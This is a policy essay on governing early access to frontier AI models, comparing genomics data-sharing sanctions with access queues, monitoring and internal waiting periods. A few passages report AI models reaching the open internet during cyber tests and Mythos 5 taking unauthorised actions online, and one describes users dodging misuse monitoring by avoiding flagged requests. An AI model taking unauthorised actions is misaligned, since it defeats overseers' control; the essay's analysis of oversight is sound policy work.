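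The regulator's copy would be worth stealing, since it would show who had which model and which flaws were still unfixed. The most sensitive fields should therefore stay with the developer, which would have to provide them on request. The EU Code already handles detailed descriptions of a model's architecture and safeguards this way.

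## Detecting and punishing breaches

A register can show who had a model and on what terms, but not whether they kept to those terms. The best public evidence on how often people break such agreements comes from genetics. NIH found 38 violations of the rules for its database of human genetic data between 2007 and July 2018, by which time it had approved 42,292 requests for access. It published a short account of each violation.

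### The NIH violations

The table sorts the cases in NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) by who was mainly at fault. Submitters are the scientists who put data into the database. Sorting the cases took some judgement, and NIH was also partly at fault in two of the submitters' cases.

| At fault | What happened | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
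| User | Did research outside the approved request | 7 | Suspended for 3 months (5 cases) or 6 months (2) |
| User | Shared data improperly or had weak security | 6 | Suspended for 1, 2, 3 and 6 months; no suspension in 2 cases |
| User | Published or presented early, or tried to | 4 | Suspended for 6 months (3 cases); withdrew an abstract (1) |
| User | Moved to a new institution without reapplying | 1 | Warning |
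| Submitter | Sent the wrong data, or set the wrong limits on their use | 8 | Corrected the data; users usually had to destroy their copies |
| NIH | Made software errors or approved requests by mistake | 12 | Fixed the error; users usually had to destroy their copies |

Users caused fewer than half of the violations, and NIH caused nearly a third. In one case, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval. In another, a submitter included 77 people who hadn't agreed to broad sharing, and NIH had to ask 64 users to destroy their copies and any analyses based on them. NIH writes that it confirmed the destruction but doesn't explain how.

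The penalties don't match the harm very well. A user who broke an embargo by presenting findings at a conference got a six-month penalty, while one who posted participants' information on a public website got a three-month penalty. Yet NIH says that breaking an embargo doesn't affect the protection of participants.

NIH also gave people little reason to report their own breaches. One user who had gone beyond an approved project reported the mistake and still received a three-month penalty, the same as most others who had committed that breach.

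### The paper that PNAS withdrew

The best-known embargo case dates from 2009. A Yale University team had used the NIH database to look for genes linked to addiction. Its paper appeared online in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* a few weeks before the data's twelve-month embargo ended that September, and the journal withdrew it.

NIH's summary doesn't name journals, but one entry seems to describe this case. NIH suspended the user from all its controlled data for six months, had the downloaded data destroyed and asked the university to explain what happened. It also quickly published an editorial in the same journal about the importance of embargoes.

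The team published its findings in another journal, *PLoS ONE*, in 2011. It could have avoided a delay of more than a year by waiting a few weeks.

### Why the true number is probably higher

NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* puts the 38 violations at 0.1% of approved requests. Users caused about one violation per 2,350 approved requests. That would be an excellent record if NIH had caught most violations, but these rates include only the ones it knows about.

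But NIH relied heavily on users to report their own violations, which its terms require them to do within 24 hours, and on breaches that were publicly visible, such as those revealed by a published paper. Someone who analysed the data for a forbidden purpose and published nothing would probably never appear in the table. NIH's own software errors were easier to find, which may be one reason they make up so much of the total. If NIH caught one in twenty of the users' violations, the true number would be 360, or 0.9% of requests.

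In 2025 GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported another 40 violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten involved only missing citations. The rest included seven security breaches, such as compromised servers, and seven cases of research outside the approved request. NIH had imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases and was still investigating nine. It often didn't punish people who reported a violation themselves and quickly fixed it, which is a better incentive than the earlier suspensions.

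GAO also found that NIH doesn't routinely check whether users encrypt the data or lock up their servers. It checks only when it has reason to suspect a problem, so it "may be missing violations".

The New York Times counted at least 63 incidents since 2007 (McIntire, 2026, *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*). The two official lists also add up to 63 without the missing citations and the five embargo cases, so the newspaper probably found the same incidents.

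#### NIH's harshest penalty

McIntire's main case shows that a suspension can do little once data have left the database. In 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied for data on about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. The application described research on sex differences in brain size. Emails from a later lawsuit show that a collaborator had called this "a sneaky way" to get data for work on race and intelligence. Pesta denies misleading NIH.

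The group published a paper on race and intelligence in August 2019. The next month, NIH ordered Pesta to stop work and began investigating. About a year later, with the investigation still open, NIH approved his request for data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which covers more than 11,000 other children. In 2021, NIH suspended him for three years, the longest suspension it had ever imposed.

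Pesta told university investigators that he had destroyed the Philadelphia data, but he couldn't be certain that a collaborator hadn't kept a copy. The ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth* says that Pesta published nothing using the study's data, but that the person he shared them with did. The suspension therefore stopped Pesta from getting more data but didn't stop others from using what they had. Another collaborator had written in an email that data were useful even for unpublished analyses, which NIH can't see.

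#### The case for and against stricter rules

In a comment to NIH, the American Medical Informatics Association asked for audits backed by "stringent civil and criminal penalties" (AMIA, 2022). The proposed NIH policy cites GAO's call for active monitoring (Federal Register, 2025).

Stricter rules can slow research. Michelman (2026) reports in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* that some projects have slowed because scientists who use the ABCD data must now meet a federal standard for highly sensitive information.

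Some researchers think NIH already refuses too many requests for data. A scientist quoted by the blog Why Evolution Is True (2022) complained that NIH had denied data to studies of intelligence, education and health because it considered the subject "stigmatizing". People who expect an honest application to fail have more reason to submit a misleading one, which is a good reason to explain refusals and let applicants appeal.

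### UK Biobank's leak

One way to stop copying is to keep the data on a central platform and have researchers do their analysis there. NIH's All of Us programme does this, and its platform alerts staff if someone moves a large amount of data.

UK Biobank also has such a platform, but in April 2026 someone offered its volunteers' data for sale on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. The data had come off the platform in breach of the researchers' agreement, according to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026). The data didn't include names or addresses, and Alibaba removed the listings before anyone bought anything.

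UK Biobank traced the data to three research institutions and cut off their access, the German broadcaster DW reported. It then blocked every other researcher while its board investigated, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). The suspension was understandable, since nobody knew how many others could do the same, but it made thousands of honest scientists wait for what a few people had done.

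UK Biobank had some warning. The Next Web reports that an investigation in March had found its data leaked dozens of times through GitHub, a code-sharing site. The charity still depended largely on researchers to keep their promises. It was building an automated system to stop participants' data from leaving the platform, and expected to finish it by the end of 2026 (IntelliNews' *UK Biobank data breach sees participant research data listed*).

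### GISAID and its critics

GISAID is a database of virus genomes that began with influenza in 2008 and became the main store of coronavirus sequences during the pandemic. Users have to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that produced the data and promise not to pass the sequences on. GISAID approves users, decides whether they have broken the terms and can cut them off.

In March 2023 an international group of scientists found genetic data from the Huanan market in Wuhan that Chinese researchers had uploaded to GISAID. The data showed traces of raccoon dogs in samples that contained the coronavirus, a finding relevant to how the pandemic began. GISAID temporarily locked some of the group out, accusing them of trying to publish before the researchers who had collected the data. The scientists replied that they had offered to work with the Chinese team.

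A few weeks later, *Science* published an investigation of GISAID in which other scientists described losing access without a clear explanation, or fearing they would. Even a short suspension is a serious penalty, because a virologist who can't see new sequences during an outbreak may be unable to work. Fear of suspension can also discourage criticism.

GISAID has a reasonable case for being strict. Some countries had been reluctant to share influenza data because they expected richer laboratories to get the credit and the vaccines, and GISAID's terms helped persuade them to share it. If GISAID never enforced those terms, these countries might stop contributing. But it could enforce them and still let someone outside GISAID hear appeals.

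### What hosting a model makes possible

A developer that runs a model on its own computers has more control than any of these databases. It can check a user's identity at every login, log what the user asks and what the model does, and withdraw access within minutes.

Logs let a developer investigate long after the event, which NIH could not do for data on a professor's home computer. Stan (2026) writes in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet, one more than it had first reported.

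But logs help detect breaches only if someone reviews them. Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter that the earliest of the incidents happened in April 2026 and that Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July. In a second letter, the office complained that Anthropic hadn't answered a question about whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

Companies that use a model for confidential work may not want the developer to keep logs. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic introduced a system that monitors automatically for misuse without keeping customers' data. Keeping no data protects trade secrets, but investigators presumably couldn't search later for misuse the monitor had missed. For a model with reduced safeguards, keeping logs for a fixed period seems worth the loss of privacy.

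A developer can revoke access quickly, but to cut someone off completely it has to know every model version they can reach. Anthropic carried out the June export directive on the day it arrived (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns*, 2026). The security firms Dragos and Cisco still kept the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026).

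#### What revocation can't undo

Cutting off a user's access doesn't remove what the model has already produced. The user can still run an attack program it wrote or exploit unfixed flaws it found. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to build its browser attack. At that rate, someone with two weeks of undetected access to a similar model would have time to build eleven such attacks.

If a user has trained another model on the frontier model's answers, that model will keep some of the frontier model's abilities after the account closes.

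A developer can revoke a stolen login only once it knows about the theft. Until then, the thief looks like an approved user.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it launched. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group found the model by combining that person's access with information from an earlier leak at another company.

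Bloomberg relied on one unnamed source, but that person supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Most other outlets repeated Bloomberg, so they add little evidence. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no sign of a breach beyond those systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published its findings. The claim that the group could also use other unreleased models is weaker, because it rests on the source's word.

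The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice it. If so, monitoring for dangerous requests would not have caught the group, because its requests were harmless even though its members weren't authorized to use the model. Anthropic would have had a better chance of noticing a contractor's login being used at odd hours, from several places, or for work unrelated to testing.

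David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He estimated that thousands of people had access across the roughly 40 companies in the programme (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). His main point is sound. If each of 2,000 people had a 0.1% chance of leaking access in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be 86%. Limiting the number of people at each partner therefore matters as much as limiting the number of partners. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but that doesn't follow from one contractor's carelessness or dishonesty.

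### Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India, months before OpenAI announced the model. Microsoft did so without approval from the joint safety board that the two companies had set up to review such releases. Windows Central describes the episode, citing The Wall Street Journal. The New Yorker later found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users didn't know about it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

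The main facts of the Indian tests are better established than those of the Mythos case. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's models, but in 2024 it confirmed to The New York Times that they had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, also testified about the tests in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

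Campbell didn't think this version of GPT-4 was very dangerous. She wanted the companies to get into the habit of following their safety procedures before the models became more powerful, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

No account mentions a penalty for Microsoft. In January 2023, soon after the test, the two companies announced that Microsoft would invest billions more in OpenAI. A developer can easily suspend a graduate student who breaks the terms, but it can hardly suspend the company that pays for its computers, so someone else has to decide on the penalty for partners like that.

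### A ladder of sanctions

Publishing the penalties would help early users know what to expect and make it harder for a developer to treat a friend more leniently than a critic. The following scale is based on the genetics cases.

| Breach | Sanction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake, reported within 24 hours and corrected | Written warning | Developer |
| Late report, or weak security after a warning | Public version of the model only, until the user fixes the problem | Developer |
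| Shared login, or use for an unapproved purpose | No early access to the next model | Developer, with an appeal to an outside panel |
| False application, or an attempt to hide a breach | No early access for two years, and a warning to other developers | Outside panel |
| Sale of access, or an attack on someone else's systems | Permanent ban, a claim for damages and a report to the police | Outside panel and the courts |

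The 24-hour limit comes from NIH, which in 2024 extended it to people who build software for handling its data. They must also send a fuller report within three business days, according to COGR's *Summary on Updates to NIH GDS Policy* (2024). That seems reasonable for AI partners too.

The third penalty is measured in models instead of months. NIH has used a six-month suspension to punish an early conference talk. If every model lasted only as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, a suspension of that length would cover about two and a half models.

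In an emergency, the developer should be able to suspend anyone immediately. It should then give a reason within one business day and decide any appeal within five. Sol's priority window lasted 13 days, so an appeal that took a month would have been decided after the window closed. A user who was wrongly suspended could have the lost days added to their early access to the next model. Mistakes do happen, as when a technical error at OpenAI reportedly cut off five researchers from its cyber programme.

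The panel could include a security expert, an experienced evaluator and someone from an early user's industry, none of them paid by the developer in the previous two years. It would see the logs in confidence. Most of the NIH cases depended on simple questions, such as whether a project matched its application, and outsiders could probably judge similar breaches in five days. Developers might still object that outsiders can't judge a technical breach that quickly.

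Penalties should usually fall on the person responsible. If a hospital's technician shares a login, cutting off the hospital would leave its patients less safe. UK Biobank suspended whole institutions, which gives them a strong reason to supervise their staff. But when an AI developer's partner protects something important, as a hospital does, the developer could remove the technician and require the hospital to pay for an audit. If the hospital had known and done nothing, suspending it as well would be fair.

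### Who can punish the developer?

A developer can break the terms of early access too. It might give an evaluator five days of access instead of the promised twenty, keep test questions it had agreed to delete, or let a favoured partner start before the others. The evaluator could sue for breach of contract, but it would probably lose access to the next model.

Governments can fine AI developers under safety and disclosure laws, but these laws wouldn't normally apply to a developer that gives an investor access ahead of its turn. Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. That maximum is 1% of the usage credits that Anthropic offered its first Glasswing partners. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of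 its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Members of Congress can ask questions in public. Some wrote to Anthropic about its security incidents, and others asked the Trump administration to explain its restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to Rep. Liccardo's office. Such letters can embarrass a company or an official, but the recipient can leave questions unanswered.

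Developers can also invite an outside review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) says the company was planning one with METR. It also describes a test at the UK's AISI in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a government tester's own arrangements can need an outside review too.

A reviewer that can't impose penalties may still have some effect. NIH would not have suspended itself over its 12 errors, but GAO was able to examine its procedures and publish the results. Eight months later, NIH cited GAO's recommendation in its proposed policy. Unlike GAO, which can investigate NIH without its permission, METR needs Anthropic's permission to investigate.

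Until there is an AI auditor with that kind of independence, contracts could make some penalties automatic. For example, a developer that gave an evaluator only five of the twenty days it had promised would have to postpone the launch by fifteen days or state the shortfall at the top of the system card. The evaluator wouldn't have to sue, and customers could decide how much to trust the test.

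## In what order access should be given

Nobody can penalise a developer for letting a favoured partner start early unless the developer has already set an order of access. OpenAI set one for GPT-2 in 2019, and the restricted releases of 2026 developed from that approach.

### GPT-2 and its partners

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a piece of text convincingly for several paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published the weights of only the smallest of four versions. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

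Four research groups got unreleased versions earlier under a written agreement. They were at Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. OpenAI wanted partners to study the model's biases, how to detect its text and how people might misuse it. The Cornell group found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version's 6.72, which suggested that the last step up in size added little danger. The Middlebury group showed that extremists could train the model to write propaganda. In August OpenAI published a template agreement that other organisations could use to share unreleased models.

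OpenAI didn't fully control the length of the delay. That same month, two recent graduates of Brown University published a replica of the full GPT-2 model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Anyone could get something close to GPT-2's abilities ten weeks before OpenAI released the original.

### Measuring each group's lead

Contreras's analysis of delays in data sharing also applies to AI models. *Data Sharing, Latency Variables and Science Commons* argues that designing rules around such delays can make agreements cheaper to negotiate. A developer with 200 partners could publish one timetable instead of negotiating with each partner separately.

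A group's knowledge latency for a model is the time from when the model is ready until the group can use it. Its rights latency is the further time until the group may publish its findings and use the model for any lawful purpose. An evaluator who gets a model early but may not discuss it until launch has a short knowledge latency and a longer rights latency.

A group's lead over the public is the number of days between when the group gets access to a model and when the public does. If defenders get a model on day 35 and the public gets it on day 70, the defenders' lead is 35 days.

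The table compares two orders of access, using invented dates. The developer's staff get the model on day 0. Evaluators, including any government testers with a thirty-day window, start on day 7 and need four weeks, roughly the 20 business days in the EU Code. Each square represents a week, and a filled square means the group has the model before the public does.

| Group | In turn | Lead | All at once | Lead |
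|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | ■■■■■■■■■■ | 70 days | ■■■■■ | 35 days |
| Evaluators | □■■■■■■■■■ | 63 days | □■■■■ | 28 days |
| Defenders | □□□□□■■■■■ | 35 days | □■■■■ | 28 days |
| Commercial partners | □□□□□□□□■■ | 14 days | □■■■■ | 28 days |
| Public | □□□□□□□□□□ | 0 days | □□□□□ | 0 days |

Giving each group access in turn doubles the public's wait but lengthens the defenders' lead by only a week. Its main advantage is that evaluators can finish four weeks of testing before any other outsider has the model. If they find that the model attacks real systems, for example, the developer can fix it before a few hundred companies connect it to their own systems.

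The defenders' extra week also depends on competitors, because the defenders' lead ends when attackers can get an equally capable model from any source, as happened with GPT-2. If a rival releases one on day 49, defenders who started on day 35 will have had 14 days, while those who started on day 7 will have had their full 28. With these dates, going in turn gives defenders more time only if no rival catches up before day 63. That is a lot to count on given Dario Amodei's estimate, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

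Overlapping the stages would work better. Evaluators could start on day 7, and defenders on day 21 if two weeks of testing had found nothing alarming. Commercial partners could follow on day 35 and the public on day 49. Defenders would get the same 28 days as in the all-at-once order, and the public would wait two extra weeks compared with that order, instead of five. Commercial partners would still have two weeks to adapt their products, and a longer lead would mostly help them against their competitors.

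Leicht expects access to be less equal, with US security agencies first, then trusted defenders, then firms that pass strict identity checks. Most other people would get the model a few months after its development, and many only through limited products. Putting intelligence agencies ahead of defenders seems like a mistake for cyber models, because an agency can benefit from a flaw as long as nobody fixes it.

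### How many partners to admit

More partners can protect more systems, but access can leak from any of them. If each partner independently has a 0.5% chance of a leak in any month, the chance of at least one leak that month is 1 − 0.995ⁿ for *n* partners, which is about 10% for 20 partners and 63% for 200.

Whether the larger group is worth the risk depends on how much it protects and how much damage a leak would do. The next table uses invented figures and assumes that the first 20 partners make the most widely used software, so the other 180 add less protection. It also assumes that each system a leak exposes cancels out one that the partners protect.

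| | 20 partners | 200 partners |
|---|---|---|
| Systems protected, out of 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Chance of a leak in a month | 10% | 63% |
| Expected net protection if a leak exposes 30 systems | 57 | 66 |
| Expected net protection if a leak exposes 60 systems | 54 | 47 |

The larger group is better if a leak would expose fewer than about 46 systems. That might well be true of a leaked login that the developer can cancel within hours, but probably not of stolen weights, which the thief could keep using.

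The risk of a leak depends as much on how long partners have access as on how many there are, so 20 partners with access for ten months create the same risk as 200 with access for one. This is a good reason to admit partners in phases. If all 200 have the model for four weeks, the chance of a leak is 61%. If the 20 that make the most important software start first and the other 180 join two weeks later, the chance falls to 40%, and the first 20 still get the full four weeks. Aspen Digital adds that a phased start gives people time to sort findings and begin repairs before more organisations get the model. That would have helped Glasswing, whose partners found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

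#### When partners are unequal

Leak risk varies a great deal among real partners. Suppose 180 of the 200 have a monthly risk of 0.2% and the other 20, with weaker security, have a risk of 3.2%. The average is still 0.5%, and the chance of a leak barely changes, at 64%. Leaving out the 20 weaker partners would cut that chance to 30%.

The weak partners may be the rural hospitals and water companies that most need help. To be as worth admitting as a partner with a 0.2% risk, each would have to protect 16 times as many systems, which a small water company never will. The developer could instead reduce their risk by giving them managed devices or having a vetted security firm run the model for them. If that brought all 20 down to 0.2%, the total chance of a leak would be 33%. Keeping them would then add only three percentage points, which seems well worth it.

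The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent, but they may not be. If fifty partners use the same contractor, one dishonest employee there could expose all fifty. A developer should therefore ask who else can access each partner's account, as the Mythos Preview case showed.

### The developer's own staff come first

The developer's staff have the longest lead, though discussions of early access usually begin with the first outsider. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimates from a METR chart that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. METR dated each internal model from when most employees could use it, so any small team that had it sooner had a longer lead.

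Staff also use the models heavily. According to a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness, quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Anthropic's own use makes up roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. These are an investor's figures, so they deserve some caution.

A developer's staff may remain the only people with access to some models. An earlier issue of Parekh's newsletter, *AI* (2026), relays an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies can safely release their most capable models. Some people at both companies have discussed keeping future models for internal use only.

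#### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

The staff's wait for access stays the same, but they must wait 14 days before one kind of use. Contreras calls these two delays knowledge latency and rights latency. NIH's 2007 embargo on publishing worked in much the same way.

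The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models helps build a better one. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. By November there was more evidence for this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that METR had found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic had also said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

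Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency lengthen that period. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, but Amodei calls it an experiment and says it may get longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

#### Is 14 days long enough?

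In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks the wait is absurdly short. He writes that even if it took six more generations of Claude for Anthropic to lose control, and nothing happened during each wait, the world would gain only 84 days.

That figure may be too high, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay of about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model,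 so they aren't independent. Lifland still welcomes the wait, partly as practice for a longer one.

Häggström wants Anthropic to wait longer whatever its competitors do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends the company with a rough calculation. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and 60% when someone else does, stopping alone would lower the odds of a good outcome. By the same reasoning, if a 60-day wait gave competitors a 25% chance of overtaking Anthropic, it would have to raise the chance of things going well under Anthropic's lead from 80% to about 87% just to break even. People who expect two extra months of safety work to achieve more than that should favour the longer wait, but nobody has good evidence either way.

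The 14-day rule has practical weaknesses too. Amodei counts writing code to filter data as part of recursive self-improvement, so the ban could cover even routine engineering, depending on who interprets it. The wait may also be only a small burden on Anthropic if it overlaps with tests the company would have run anyway before giving most staff the model.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter version that would be easier to check. The developer would file a hash of the model's weights with an auditor, and could then use that model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. An auditor could authorise earlier use in an emergency, for example if the new model was needed to counter one that was already causing damage.

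#### Should the public get the model first?

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes reversing the usual order by barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. He reasons that using a model to build a more powerful one is riskier than selling it, so a company that considers a model too risky to release shouldn't use it for research either. Brinton makes a similar proposal.

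This would stop staff from racing ahead in secret, and millions of users would probably find faults that a company's own tests had missed. AdamYedidia likes the proposal but doubts that 90 days without incident would show much about whether the model is safe for building its successor. That doubt seems right, because a model that behaves well as a customer-service assistant may behave differently when it has a research lab's computers and a chance to shape the next model.

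Patel's rule could also shorten early access for the people who should get the model before the public. In the overlapping order, the public gets the model on day 49, so capabilities research would start on day 139. Every extra day for evaluators or defenders would delay that research by a day, giving the developer a strong reason to cut their time. A model such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers too easy for criminals to misuse, could never be used for that research, even though Anthropic is worried about criminals, not its own researchers.

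Putting capabilities researchers in the queue with everyone else would be simpler. They could start on day 21 if, as with defenders, evaluators had tested the model for two weeks and found nothing alarming. A bad result would then hold up the developer's own research as well as its partners' work.

### How far the genomics rules carry over

The genomics agreements have been a useful guide to dates, records and penalties, but geneticists wrote them for a different kind of product. Some of their rules suit AI models well, but others would do harm if applied to them.

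NIH and the Wellcome Trust could demand daily release of the data from the public Human Genome Project because they paid for nearly all of its human sequencing. Private investors pay for most frontier models, so no funder can insist that everyone gets them at once. But a funder can still attach conditions to its money. A government that buys a model, or provides computing power for training it, could require the developer to publish its timetable for access and its criteria for choosing partners. For other models, UK Biobank and FinnGen are a better precedent, because they gave paying companies early access for an announced period.

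AI developers want protection from distillation, their equivalent of being scooped, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on their models' answers. Leicht argues that developers can't earn back their research costs if they have only six months before this happens. The Toronto statement's narrow protection for producers carries over to this case. A developer could ban the training of competing models and leave other research unrestricted.

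A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, so it can start a new partner on a two-week trial. This lets it admit people faster than a genomics data access committee does, provided it monitors what they do. Kembery and colleagues recommend developing reversible ways for developers to let users fine-tune and adapt models. The committees' stricter approach still makes sense for model weights and working attack programs, because a partner can keep them.

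Because a model can be switched off, a hospital that has built its security around one can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Geneticists who have downloaded data don't face this risk. Kembery and colleagues want governments to consider how to help people harmed when access is withdrawn. Developers could start by promising notice before they withdraw access, except in an emergency.

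A leak of genetic data harms the people who gave their DNA, and waiting doesn't help them. The victims of a misused cyber model are usually strangers who never agreed to the risk, but delay can protect them because an attack on a flaw stops working once everyone has installed the fix. Priority windows therefore suit cyber models better than they suited private medical data. They are much less useful for biology models, where controlled access works better, as it does for genetic data.

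**How long the product lasts.** A twelve-month embargo covers 5% of the life of a dataset that scientists use for twenty years. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's newest model for 69 days, and 5% of that is about three and a half days. That might be a fair lead for a commercial partner, but it's far too short for evaluators to design tests or for a hospital to install patches. Their work takes just as long when models are replaced sooner. AI developers should copy the embargo's fixed, published end date, but set the length of early access by the work each group has to do.

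### One queue for several developers

An organisation that wants early access currently has to apply to each developer separately. A queue shared by all developers would let a water company, for example, prove its identity and security once. It would also stop a developer from gaining an advantage by giving evaluators less time than its competitors do.

Competition law limits how far developers can agree on who gets early access. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a news service whose members could make it hard for their competitors to join. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed on a list of security firms to admit, a firm that all three left out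 could bring a similar case.

Developers that agreed to delay their launches so that evaluators had more time might not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

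Companies have more room to cooperate on standards and security. They could publish common criteria, accept the same independent security check and share information about flaws, while each decided for itself whom to admit and when. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice whether it would challenge a particular plan. They should keep launch dates, prices and the names of rejected applicants out of any shared system.

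The waiting period for staff has the same limit. Anthropic can lengthen its wait from 14 days to 60 on its own, but if it and OpenAI agreed to wait 60 days, they would be competitors agreeing to slow down their research. A law like the one Amodei proposes would avoid most of this problem, because each company would be following a public rule. Congress could also set minimum times for evaluators and defenders, and leave developers to compete on everything else.
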